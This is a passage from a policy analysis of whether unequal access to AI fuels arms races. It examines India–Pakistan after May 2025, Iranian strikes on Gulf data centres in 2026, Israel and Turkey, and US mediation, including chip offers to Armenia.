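Older weapons probably caused most of the deaths. The Stimson Center puts the total below 200 and attributes more than 50 to artillery and other fire across the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir.

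Drones made the crisis harder to control. Because Pakistan denied its first drone attack, many Pakistanis saw India's retaliatory strikes on targets around Lahore and Karachi as unprovoked. Both governments later said they had managed the risks carefully. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India Pakistan war* questions this account and describes much of the fighting as improvised.

### AI-assisted targeting and cyberattacks

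The most detailed claim about AI comes from Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the Indian army's information systems during the conflict. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation* reports that he told a briefing in October 2025 that the army had combined 23 software applications into one picture of the battlefield. He said it had also fed live data and 26 years of records on Pakistani movements into a model to predict where guns and missile units would be along the border. Sahni said the predictions were 94% accurate and that humans stayed in control of the strikes. Another tool forecast wind and weather 48 hours ahead for long-range artillery.

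It is quite plausible that India used such tools, since guns near a static front tend to return to the same positions.

The 94% figure is almost impossible to interpret because Sahni did not explain what he was counting. Suppose there are 1,000 places where a gun might be, and 20 of them have one. A model that called every place empty would be 98% accurate but would find no guns. A model that judged both occupied and empty places correctly 94% of the time would find about 19 of the 20 guns, but it would also flag about 59 empty places. An army that fired at every flagged place would waste about three-quarters of its shells. No outside investigator has published a check of the figure.

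The evidence about cyberattacks is less reliable. Pakistani media reported that hackers had disabled about 70% of India's power grid. The Indian government denied this, and an outage that large would have been widely noticed. Police in the Indian state of Maharashtra counted about 1.5 million attempted cyberattacks after the Pahalgam attack and said that only 150 had succeeded. Most such attempts are trivial, and investigators often cannot tell a government's hackers from volunteers.

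Forgery was one use of AI that outsiders could check. During the fighting, a fake video of Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets spread widely. Making it required no access deal and very little compute.

### Who is following whom?

Mirza and Mujahid argue that India leads an AI arms race in South Asia and forces Pakistan to follow. Pakistan's air force opened its AI centre a year after India created its Defence AI Council, which gives their argument some support. But Pakistan has sometimes led in drones. It used its armed Burraq drone in combat in 2015, before India had a comparable drone of its own, and Mirza and Mujahid write that the Turkish Akinci put Pakistan ahead in 2023. India ordered its MQ-9Bs the following year, although it had wanted them for much longer.

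They also advise Pakistan to choose a few projects carefully rather than copy everything India does. They worry that India, with its far larger economy, could exhaust Pakistan by drawing it into an expensive race. If Pakistan took this advice, it would react to India much less strongly than their main argument suggests.

Indian officials usually cite China as their reason for arming. In Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), Sahni said the army's AI tools were not aimed at any one country and would be used on all of India's borders. The army's deployments suggest the concern about China is real. Before 2020, about 25 Indian divisions faced Pakistan and 12 faced China. After a deadly clash with Chinese troops that year, India converted one of its main attack formations for mountain warfare against China.

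This does little to reassure Pakistan, because software that finds guns in the Himalayas can probably be adapted to find them in Punjab. China's help to Pakistan also makes it hard for India to separate the two threats. China supplied about 80% of Pakistan's imported arms in 2020–24, and Sahni said it had supported Pakistan both openly and covertly during the conflict. Dawn's *How South Asian military calculus has changed after May 2025* (2026) finds that China now figures more prominently in India's planning against Pakistan. India may therefore see an improvement in Chinese military AI as a future improvement in Pakistan's. Both countries' arguments can be right, since India can be arming against China while Pakistan arms against India.

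### Two debates about American AI

When Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026, the Indian government treated the model as a threat to the country's banks. The finance minister called a meeting of bank and cybersecurity chiefs, and the government formed a panel to assess the risks. India's payments operator and the payments company Paytm sought early access.

Pradhan (2026), in *The Making of a Mythos*, a paper for an Indian defence institute, objects that a private American company was deciding who could protect themselves, with no treaty or law to hold it to account. She wrote in May, before Anthropic extended access to organisations in India, and set out four options:

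- India could buy access, which would be quick but expensive and would last only as long as the seller wished.
- It could work through Indian firms such as Infosys that already had partners with access, though those partners would probably keep the most valuable knowledge.
- It could replace foreign software with its own. The defence ministry has been trying this with an operating system called Maya since 2021, and progress has been slow.
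- It could run Indian and open-weight models on its own machines, which Pradhan thinks may be the best balance for now.

Pradhan doubts that access alone would help much, because Indian institutions are slow to install fixes. Over 270 electricity substations lacked modern firewalls in 2025. She says India has to keep up with China's cyber abilities, and does not discuss Pakistan.

*From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (Zeeshan Ahmad, 2026), published in a Pakistani newspaper, compares American AI partnerships with the nuclear help the United States offered friendly countries in the 1950s. Pakistan received some of that help and later faced sanctions over its nuclear programme, including under the Pressler Amendment, which ended most American military aid in 1990. Ahmad concludes that the United States shares knowledge only on terms that let it withdraw access, and sees the sudden ban on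 foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026 as a new example. China's rival offer includes a new international AI organisation and 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. That is a modest number for so many countries, and training does not supply them with chips.

Zeeshan Ahmad's examples of who could lose access include an Indian hospital as well as a Pakistani university. Both writers mainly fear the supplier, so neither gives much support to the claim that unequal access makes neighbours arm against each other. Mirza and Mujahid come closer to that claim, because they list American, Russian and Israeli help among India's military advantages. But they mean weapons, training and joint research, rather than chips or frontier models.

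### What the two countries have bought since

The Stimson Center predicted in May 2025 that each side's setbacks would drive its next purchases. This has held up fairly well.

After losing modern aircraft, India approved a military package worth 3.6 trillion rupees (about $40 billion), which includes more Rafale fighters, American maritime patrol aircraft, submarines and air defences. Shah (2026) criticises the package in *India's $40B Military Modernisation Plan* as a danger to the region. Submarines had no part in the fighting of May 2025, so India would have wanted at least some of this modernisation anyway.

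In August 2025, after struggling to stop Indian missiles and doing little damage with its own, Pakistan announced an Army Rocket Force Command for missiles with conventional warheads. Hindustan Times' *Cash-strapped Pakistan’s jet, missile display exposes reliance on China, Turkey* (2026) reports that Pakistan has also displayed new Chinese air-defence missiles and a Turkish anti-drone system. *बार-बार हार कर भी नहीं सुधरा Pakistan!* (2026), from the Hindi news site Prabhasakshi, cites Indian intelligence that China may deliver J-20 stealth fighters to Pakistan in early 2027. China has long refused to export the J-20, so this claim needs better evidence, but even unconfirmed it could strengthen the case in Delhi for buying more fighters.

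Both countries are buying more drones. StratNews Global's *India Pakistan drone skirmishes signal new era in regional military rivalry* carries a Reuters report, based on interviews with 15 people, that calls this a drone arms race. An Indian drone industry association, which has an interest in a high figure, estimates that India could spend up to $470 million on drones over one to two years, about three times as much as before. The Tribune's *Operation Sindoor accelerated indigenous drone development and counter measures* provides more solid evidence, reporting that the Indian army's training command had taught more than 50,000 people to operate drones by March 2026.

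The published purchases look mostly like general rearmament, which the conflict probably accelerated and enlarged. The two countries are reacting to each other's aircraft, missiles and drones, but there is hardly any sign that either bought anything because of the other's AI. Even the high estimate for drones is a little over 1% of the value of India's $40 billion package, and AI is a small part of what a drone costs. But a reaction in software could easily be missing from lists of published purchases.

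In *Stability under Pressure*, a Pakistani view of the crisis for the French institute Ifri, Akhtar (2026) describes Pakistan's modernisation as having no arms-race logic. She means that Pakistan wants to keep its deterrent credible, not match India weapon for weapon. But she also explains the modernisation as a response to India's growing forces. Most definitions of an arms race include such a response if it is fast enough and India responds in turn.

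The case of India and Pakistan offers little support for the four-link claim. India can buy American chips more easily than Pakistan can, but this seems to have played no part in starting the conflict and very little part in the arming that followed.

### Could AI find Pakistan's nuclear launchers?

Akhtar argues that nuclear deterrence worked in May 2025 "at the level at which it was designed to work", because it prevented a general war, but that it was never going to stop every limited strike. *Pakistan's nuclear deterrence promises under scrutiny as conventional military build-up rises* (IANS, 2026) summarises a harsher verdict from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Pakistan promised that its doctrine of "full-spectrum deterrence" would deter aggression at every level, and according to the *Bulletin* that promise proved false.

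Both judgements can be correct. India hit targets deep in Pakistan, so the doctrine did not deter limited attacks, but neither army tried to seize territory. It is harder to show that nuclear weapons caused this restraint, since India said from the start that it wanted a limited operation. Akhtar's account of what the doctrine was designed to do seems rather narrow, because her own description of it includes deterring "limited incursions".

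Pakistan's deterrent depends on its weapons surviving an attack. Pakistan has no nuclear-powered submarines, and its submarine-launched missile, the Babur-3, is still in development. The country relies heavily on truck-mounted missiles, which survive mainly by moving and hiding. To destroy one, India would have to find the truck among thousands of others, distinguish it from decoys, track it, and hit it before it moved again. AI could help most with finding and tracking the trucks, by comparing satellite images, drone footage and radio signals faster than human analysts can.

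Suppose, for illustration, that Pakistan has 100 such launchers and India has a 94% chance of destroying each one. On average six would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be about 0.2%. Even at 99% per launcher, the chance of destroying them all would be only 37%. If six missiles survived and missile defences had an 80% chance of stopping each one, at least one would probably still get through. These figures assume that each launcher's fate is independent of the others', which may not be true. India might find most of the launchers at once if it broke into their communications, while one good type of decoy could fool the same model repeatedly.

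Effective AI tracking of Pakistan's launchers would give Pakistan a reason to buy more launchers, decoys and submarines, a reaction to its rival's AI that the published purchases do not show. It would also weaken the main reason to think preventive war unlikely between the two states, which is the enormous damage a nuclear war would do. An Indian government that believed it could destroy nearly all of Pakistan's launchers might expect much less damage. Pakistan, fearing this, might scatter its launchers early in a crisis or let junior officers fire them, which would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

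The public evidence that India can use AI to find Pakistan's mobile nuclear launchers is weak. Akhtar lists AI-enabled surveillance among the pressures on Pakistan's deterrent but does not test how well it works. Mirza and Mujahid write that Indian swarm drones can target nuclear delivery vehicles, but their source is a news item about the army receiving the drones. Sahni's 94% figure was for guns and missile units near the border, an area India has watched for decades, while Pakistan can hide nuclear launchers hundreds of kilometres inside its territory. Most of the known Indian targets in May 2025 were buildings, air bases and radars, which are far easier to find than mobile launchers.

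There is better evidence that India is improving its surveillance. In October 2024, before the conflict, it approved 52 new surveillance satellites. Several dozen satellites would pass over a given road far more often than a handful would, but a truck could still move between passes, and clouds block the view of satellites that rely on ordinary cameras.

Pakistan does not appear to be panicking, judging by estimates of its warheads. SIPRI's estimates, which Akhtar cites, put Pakistan at 170 warheads in 2024, 2025 and 2026, while India rose from 172 to 190. But Pakistan publishes no figures, and a government worried about surveillance might hide its warheads better rather than build more, which outsiders would have trouble detecting.

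## The Gulf states, Israel and Iran

The Gulf is a harder test of the four-link claim than South Asia, because it has had large access deals, a wide gap in compute and then a war. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar buy American chips in bulk. Israel has engineers and an arms industry of its own, while sanctions stop Iran from buying advanced chips openly. On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Iran was more likely attacking its neighbours for being American partners than for their lead in AI.

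The Gulf monarchies also compete with one another over AI, and this competition has so far had little to do with Iran or weapons.

### Competition among the monarchies

The UAE and Saudi Arabia each plan thousands of megawatts of data centres and are looking for customers far outside the Gulf. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* reports that the UAE has committed $1 billion to AI infrastructure and services in Africa, and that G42 leads a similar deal in Vietnam. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have both proposed "digital embassies", which would let a foreign government keep data in a Gulf data centre under that government's laws.

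AI competition among the Gulf states looks more like the rivalry between their airlines than an arms race. Emirates and Qatar Airways each built a hub much larger than its home market needed, and neither country had to respond militarily.

The monarchies do have more serious quarrels. Saudi Arabia and the UAE helped blockade Qatar from 2017 to 2021. In December 2025, at the Yemeni port of Mukalla, Saudi aircraft bombed a shipment that Riyadh said contained Emirati weapons for separatists. Neither dispute was about technology, but if relations got much worse, a rival might worry more about what Emirati AI could do. CSIS describes police systems in Abu Dhabi and Dubai that analyse images from thousands of cameras, and similar software could monitor a border.

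### Iran under sanctions

Sanctions and export controls mainly limit the scale of Iran's AI computing. A few smuggled servers can run an open-weight model, and Iran has a national AI platform supported by a data centre at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. Small chips are even harder to keep out. Ukrainian investigators have for years found Western electronics in Iranian-designed Shahed drones, and in 2025 they reported finding a small Nvidia AI computer in one that Russia had launched. But Iran has no realistic way to smuggle in the 100,000 chips that a large Gulf data centre might hold.

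Iran could hit a Gulf data centre with even a basic Shahed drone, which flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, because a data centre is large and doesn't move. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts the cost of Stargate UAE, the first 1,000 MW of the Emirati campus, at $30 billion. At that rate, 200 MW would cost about $6 billion. Most outside estimates of a Shahed's price fall between $20,000 and $50,000.

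If Iran sends 50 drones at $35,000 each and air defences have a 95% chance of stopping each one, the salvo costs $1.75 million and there is about a 92% chance that at least one drone gets through. Firing a $4 million Patriot missile at every drone would cost the defender $200 million. Guns and smaller interceptors are much cheaper, and one Shahed would not destroy a 200 MW site. But Winter-Levy, quoted in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026), warns that an attacker could take a data centre offline by hitting some of its chillers. A state with hardly any advanced chips can therefore do a lot of harm to a neighbour that has far more.

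### The strikes of 1 March 2026

The war began on 28 February, when American and Israeli strikes on Tehran and other cities killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and senior commanders, according to a Xinhua report in China Daily (2026). Iran then fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf neighbours that host American forces.

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), at first reported only that "objects" had hit one of its UAE data centres and started a fire. About 60 of its services in the region went down, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. On 2 March AWS said drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE, in a statement quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. It said the strikes had damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that water from the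 firefighting had done further damage. Kahn reports outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software. Government bodies also used the affected services, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026).

Even the time of the attack is uncertain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, puts it before sunrise, as does the researcher Dennis Murphy in Asia Times. But AWS recorded the hit on one site at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, which is 4:30 p.m. in the UAE. Someone may have mistaken the Pacific time for local time.

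Accounts of the damage in Bahrain differ more seriously.

| Account | What happened in Bahrain |
|---|---|
| AWS | A drone strike close to one facility damaged it |
| RUSI | Debris from a nearby strike damaged it |
| Fars, an Iranian news agency quoted by Kahn | Iran targeted the site deliberately |
| Murphy | The site was hit, but it is less clear that Iran meant to hit it |

AWS probably knew where the drone came down, but not where Iran had aimed it. Fars had a motive to present a near miss or an accident as a success. The public evidence is not enough to establish whether Iran was targeting AWS in Bahrain. In the UAE, direct hits on two AWS sites are hard to explain as coincidence, and RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran targeted them deliberately.

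### Iran's reasons and later threats

Fars said the Bahrain strike was meant to find out what part such centres played in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work, presumably by seeing what stopped working. The US military used AWS for some computing, and several news organisations reported that it had used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, to identify targets in Iran. But Murphy cites a Just Security analysis that US rules do not allow military data to be kept outside the United States or its bases without special permission. RUSI thinks it very unlikely that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel used the buildings it hit.

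RUSI suggests other motives for the strikes, which damaged the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, used up scarce air-defence missiles and disrupted ordinary life. Murphy is more sceptical that Iran had any special interest in data centres. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE, some of which hit airports and hotels, and he thinks it may have struck the data centres because they were large, fragile and lacked their own air defences. These explanations are compatible, since Iran could have chosen the data centres because they were both valuable and easy to hit.

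The threats became more specific over the following weeks. Tasnim, another Iranian news agency, listed offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia as "legitimate targets". On 31 March state media named more companies, including Apple, Meta, Intel and Palantir, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes on Data Centres Signal a New War Frontier*. The next day a strike in Bahrain started fires at a telecoms company's headquarters that hosts AWS equipment, as Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026) reports.

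Iran's Revolutionary Guards called their claimed attack on an Amazon cloud computing centre in Bahrain a "first practical warning" and threatened to punish other companies if the assassinations of Iranians continued, according to The Express Tribune's *IRGC says 'attacked, destroyed' Amazon cloud computing centre in Bahrain*. On 2 April they said they had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but the emirate's media office said the report was false.

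In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) gives their reason as retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. The Guards had already claimed in April to have destroyed Amazon's centre in Bahrain, so at least one claim was exaggerated. But they probably did not invent everything, because AWS's own reports of damage in Bahrain grew from one facility in early March to several groups of data centres by September.

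### The data centres in Tehran

Iran's data centres also came under attack, though the best-known target may not have been one. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a building of the state-run Bank Sepah, which pays the salaries of much of Iran's military. The Jerusalem Post called the building the bank's data centre. Iran International, an opposition outlet in London, called it a "digital security center" in *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026). An Iranian news agency cited in ARY News' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026) described it as an administrative building. An Iranian military spokesman quoted in IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026) said it was a branch.

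The building may well have housed servers, but the published accounts do not prove it. The failure of the bank's online services is not proof, because an apparent cyberattack had disrupted them the day before. Both sides also had reasons to describe the building as they did, since a payroll computer for the Guards sounds more like a military target than a bank branch does.

Iranian state media reported that an American-Israeli strike on Sharif University on 6 April had damaged the data centre behind the national AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). Israel had said it would attack military infrastructure inside Iranian universities. The strike also damaged laboratories and a mosque, so the AI platform may not have been the main target.

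### Did an AI gap cause the war?

The strikes are good evidence that compute can become a target once a war has begun. CSIS had warned of this as war approached, citing the 2019 drone attack that disrupted nearly half of Saudi Arabia's oil production.

Iran's attacks on data centres are weak evidence that an AI gap caused the war, because Iran did not start it. Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, gives Iran's alleged nuclear programme as the stated reason for the American and Israeli attack, which fits what both governments had been saying for years. If the war was preventive, it was aimed at a possible Iranian nuclear weapon.

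Iran also did not act like a state trying to stop its neighbours from getting ahead in AI. Such a state would want to attack before the chips arrived, and its first target would be Stargate UAE. Iran instead waited until it was under attack, then hit ordinary cloud facilities in regions that Amazon had opened in 2019 and 2022, before the large chip deals. It threatened Stargate UAE only in April, in a video with a map of the site. The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had already come under attack, so Iran would have had reasons to fire in that direction even if the campus had nothing to do with AI.

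AI might also have contributed by making the United States and Israel more confident that they could find and hit targets in Iran. But the two had already bombed Iran in June 2025, and their advantage in aircraft and intelligence is much older than Claude. No published evidence shows that they would have held back without AI.

The war may have increased the Gulf's access to American technology. In July, while the fighting continued, Washington let the Emirati armed forces buy advanced chips without a licence, and Qatar's deal followed in November. *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* (2026), published in the Saudi newspaper Arab News, took a July tour by US Secretary of State Marco Rubio as a sign that Washington now valued the Gulf for AI infrastructure as well as oil and bases. A common enemy seems to have brought the United States and its Gulf buyers closer, whereas the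 four-link claim starts with the deals and ends with the war.

### What happened to the Gulf's plans

Some of Amazon's cloud customers lost data permanently. AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres kept apart so that a fire or power cut in one does not affect the others. In September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). It also could not restore data held only in Bahrain. The damage there exceeded what AWS had designed its multi-zone services to survive, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

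Keeping copies in several zones works well against accidents. If each of three zones had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, all three would fail in the same year about once in a million years. But an enemy who can hit one zone can usually hit the others. Most AWS customers recovered by moving to other regions, but that is awkward for a government that wants to keep its data in the country.

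Sources told Reuters that the first phase of the Emirati campus would continue with extra protection, while the rest would probably be spread around the country. Officials were considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned.

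Moving military data to separate sites in the mountains could also give an enemy less of a legal excuse to hit other data centres. RUSI explains that an attacker may lawfully hit a data centre with both civilian and military users if the military benefit outweighs the civilian harm, but that outsiders cannot tell who is using a commercial cloud. However, the separate military sites would be more obvious targets, and every new site needs air defences that could otherwise protect an airport or a power station.

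Investment has slowed less than one might expect. The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September that Humain was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion for data centres and said its building plans were on schedule (*مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*, 2026). *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum in June insisted that big companies would not leave, but people who do business in the Gulf would be likely to say so.

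OpenAI has been more cautious about leasing space. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the Emirati campus but had not signed a lease by September. In November it signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services. Funds from the region were also discussing whether to join an OpenAI financing round of $20–30 billion, according to Lee (2026) in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. If they invested, the Gulf would own more of a company whose models it depends on.

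Building has continued all the same, and in December Telecompaper reported that preparations for the next phase of the campus were under way.

### Israel and Turkey

Israel and Turkey put much of their AI into weapons that their own companies design. Some of these, such as Israel's Harop drone and Turkey's TB3, carry their own computers and can keep flying if a distant data centre fails. The Gulf states that host data centres are trying to build similar industries, and the UAE has had a large state-owned arms group, EDGE, since 2019. But their biggest AI investments are still in the data centres, which mostly run foreign chips.

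Israel depends on foreign companies more than its reputation suggests. Amazon and Google have long-term contracts with its military, and RUSI notes that the military used cloud-hosted AI during the war in Gaza. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after press reports that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Israel has enough engineers to move such work elsewhere, which might be much harder for a state that relies on outside staff as well as rented chips. The United States has also promised to preserve Israel's military edge over its neighbours, and has made no such promise to any Gulf monarchy.

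An army that has its own software does not necessarily use it well. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. At that rate, roughly 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. The army disputed the account and said analysts checked targets independently.

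Turkey's arms industry has grown in good part because foreign suppliers refused to sell to it. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme in 2019 because it had bought Russian air defences. In 2020 Canada stopped selling it cameras for its best-known drone, the TB2, after Azerbaijan used the drone against Armenian forces, and the Turkish company Aselsan supplied a replacement. Turkey has since become a supplier itself, and its customers for the larger Akıncı drone include Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. Turkey armed itself because it feared its allies would cut off its access to technology, rather than because it feared a neighbour with better access.

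Israel and Turkey have also become more hostile to each other. In April 2025 Israel bombed an air base in Syria where Turkey reportedly planned to station forces, and the two governments then held talks on avoiding a clash. Neither would need an exclusive chip deal to compete with the other in autonomous weapons. Their military budgets don't yet suggest such a competition, since Israel's fell in 2025 while Turkey's grew.

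## Outside powers as referees

On 9 September 2025 Israeli aircraft bombed a building in Doha, Qatar, in an attempt to kill Hamas leaders. Israel and Qatar are both close partners of the United States. Three weeks later President Trump had Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, phone his Qatari counterpart from the White House to apologise. Trump also signed an order that treats an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to American security. Both countries are now expected to receive large numbers of American chips, as Azernews' *Qatar and Israel set to receive half a million AI chips* (2026) reports.

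The United States was acting as an external arbiter, an outside power that regional rivals rely on to end crises, establish facts or guarantee terms. Some arbiters also try to keep two rivals' forces at a chosen ratio. An arbiter can be good at one of these jobs and bad at the others.

| Service | What the outside power does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a crisis | Persuades both sides to stop | American pressure on Pakistan to leave Kargil in 1999 |
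| Establishing facts | Finds out who attacked, or what a site is for | American satellite images of Indian troops in 2001–02 |
| Holding a ratio | Controls how many arms each side gets | American aid to Greece and Turkey |
| Guaranteeing an agreement | Promises to act if one side breaks it | Russian peacekeepers in Nagorno-Karabakh from 2020 |

### Brokered bargaining

Most theories of nuclear crises have two players because scholars built them around the United States and the Soviet Union. In *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments* (2018), Moeed Yusuf argues that a crisis between regional nuclear powers has a third player, the United States, and he calls the three-way interaction "brokered bargaining". Each rival wants the best outcome it can get but fears defying the United States completely, since American support could decide the crisis. The United States cares more about stopping the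 fighting than about who gains from it. A rival can therefore seek American help either by showing restraint or by making war look close.

In 1999 Pakistani forces occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of Kashmir. Pakistan hoped outsiders would help end the crisis while it still held the ground. The United States and other powers instead told it to withdraw and threatened it with isolation and economic harm. India fought to retake the positions but limited the fighting, partly to keep the support of foreign governments.

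After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India mobilised its army and stayed close to war with Pakistan for ten months. The United States vouched for Pakistan's promises to act against militants. It also pressured India by warning Americans against travelling there, which hurt the Indian economy. After the Mumbai attacks of 2008, India threatened force at times but relied almost entirely on the United States to get Pakistan to act.

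None of these crises became a major war, and Yusuf, who later served as Pakistan's national security adviser, gives American diplomacy much of the credit. But the United States intervened in every crisis, so there is no way to compare them with one in which it stayed out. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives more credit to Indian and Pakistani leaders, who it says contained the escalation rather well. Yusuf and Zeb (2026) find no public evidence that Pakistan prepared to use nuclear weapons in any of the crises. They describe missile tests and similar signals largely as noise, meant to warn the enemy and outsiders. If they are right, American officials may have worked hardest to prevent a nuclear war that Pakistan was not preparing to fight.

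### Pivotal deterrence

In 2003, the political scientist Timothy Crawford described a related strategy that he called pivotal deterrence. An outside power, the pivot, tries to stop two states from attacking each other by leaving them unsure whose side it would take. Knopf (2006), in a review of Crawford's *Pivotal Deterrence*, explains that the right threat depends on what each state needs from the pivot. If a state would attack only with the pivot's help, the pivot can restrain it by threatening to stay neutral. If the state would attack as long as the pivot stayed out, the pivot has to threaten to help the victim.

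Suppose each rival would gain 2 units from a war in which the outside power stayed out and lose 3 units from one in which it joined the enemy. Attacking then makes sense only if the chance of the outside power joining the enemy is below 40%. If both rivals put that chance at 50%, neither attacks. But if the outside power promises to support one of them whatever happens, that rival no longer risks having to fight it and may start a war.

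A promise to oppose whoever attacked first would be simpler, and probably better, if everyone could agree on who that was. In practice, each side may try to manoeuvre its rival into escalating so that the outside power blames the rival. Crawford calls this the "blame game". An outside power that cannot establish the facts has more reason to stay ambiguous about whom it would oppose.

Pivotal deterrence is likely to fail if either rival has another useful ally. In a 2016 article, Yusuf and Kirk use this to explain why the United States kept Greece and Turkey from war over Cyprus in the 1960s but could not stop India and Pakistan from fighting in 1965. In 1964 President Johnson warned Turkey that NATO might not defend it against the Soviet Union if it invaded Cyprus, and Turkey held back. Pakistan, by contrast, could turn to China, and India to the Soviet Union. But Turkey did invade Cyprus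 in 1974, when its alternatives were hardly better, so the lack of another ally does not guarantee restraint.

Yusuf and Kirk find that American pivotal deterrence generally helped in the three crises after 1998, when other great powers supported it, but they warn that later crises may be harder. In AI, the United States has such leverage over two rivals mainly through advanced chips, since either can get open-weight models elsewhere.

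### The ceasefire of May 2025

The United States was slow to involve itself in the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan. On 8 May, the second day, Vice-President JD Vance called the war "fundamentally none of our business". By 10 May he and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had been phoning both sides. President Trump announced a ceasefire on social media before either government did, and Rubio said the two countries would also discuss a broad set of issues at a neutral site.

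India gave a different account. Its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said that Pakistan's head of military operations had called his Indian counterpart that afternoon and that the two officers had agreed to stop fighting. Misri also said that Prime Minister Narendra Modi told Trump in June that India had never accepted mediation and never would. Trump has often said that he ended the conflict by threatening to stop trading with both countries, but India denies that trade came up in the talks. Pakistan thanked Trump and nominated him for the Nobel Peace Prize.

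The two accounts are partly compatible, because American diplomats could have persuaded both governments to allow a ceasefire that the officers then agreed directly with each other. India had a reason to deny mediation whether or not it took place, because it has long insisted, citing a 1972 agreement with Pakistan, that the two countries settle their disputes between themselves. Pakistan, the weaker side, wants outsiders involved in Kashmir and had just as much reason to exaggerate the American role.

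This roughly fits the theory of brokered bargaining, although a theory that allows India to use American help and then deny it is hard to disprove. The United States probably helped end the crisis but did little else as an arbiter. It published no findings on the disputed aircraft losses or drone attacks, the talks at a neutral site did not take place that year, and nobody guaranteed the ceasefire. China's foreign minister later said China had mediated too, which India also denied. Public accounts of the diplomacy mention trade but not chips or AI models.

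### Chips for Armenia

AI played a clearer part in American mediation between Armenia and Azerbaijan. The two countries had fought for decades over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mainly Armenian region inside Azerbaijan. Azerbaijan recaptured much of the area in 2020 and the rest in September 2023, while Russia's peacekeepers did not intervene. On 8 August 2025 the two leaders met Trump at the White House and signed a declaration that they intended to make peace. Their foreign ministers only initialled the treaty itself, according to *Armenia and Azerbaijan Agree on Next Steps at White House Summit*.

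Each country also signed its own agreements with the United States. Hetq's *Texts of Three MOUs Signed by Armenia and the U.S* and Mammadov's *Text of MoU on Strategic Partnership between Azerbaijan and United States published* (2025) contain the memoranda of that day. Fuller charters followed in 2026. The website of the President of Azerbaijan published the *Charter on Strategic Partnership* (2026), and the Embassy of Armenia to the United States published the *Charter on Comprehensive Strategic Partnership* (2026).

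| | Armenia | Azerbaijan |
|---|---|---|
| Memoranda, August 2025 | A partnership on AI and semiconductors, with help towards better treatment under US export controls | A working group on transport, AI investment and defence sales |
| Charters, 2026 | Controls to stop the diversion of AI technology, cyber defence, arms sales | AI data centres, cyber defence, arms sales |
| Chips | Wider approval for one large data centre | No published number |
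| Military equipment | US drones worth $11 million | An undisclosed number of boats |

*A greater US presence in the Caucasus* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, is the source for the drones, and a report by the German broadcaster DW (2026) is the source for the boats.

The offer of chips became public only a year later. *The US paid for a peace deal in Nvidia chips* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that American negotiators promised wider approval of chip purchases for an Armenian data centre to encourage Armenia to make peace. The Journal's sources took part in the talks and may have overstated the importance of their own offer. According to OSW, peace had already taken hold in practice by the time of the summit, and Armenia had strong reasons to settle regardless of the offer because it had lost the territory.

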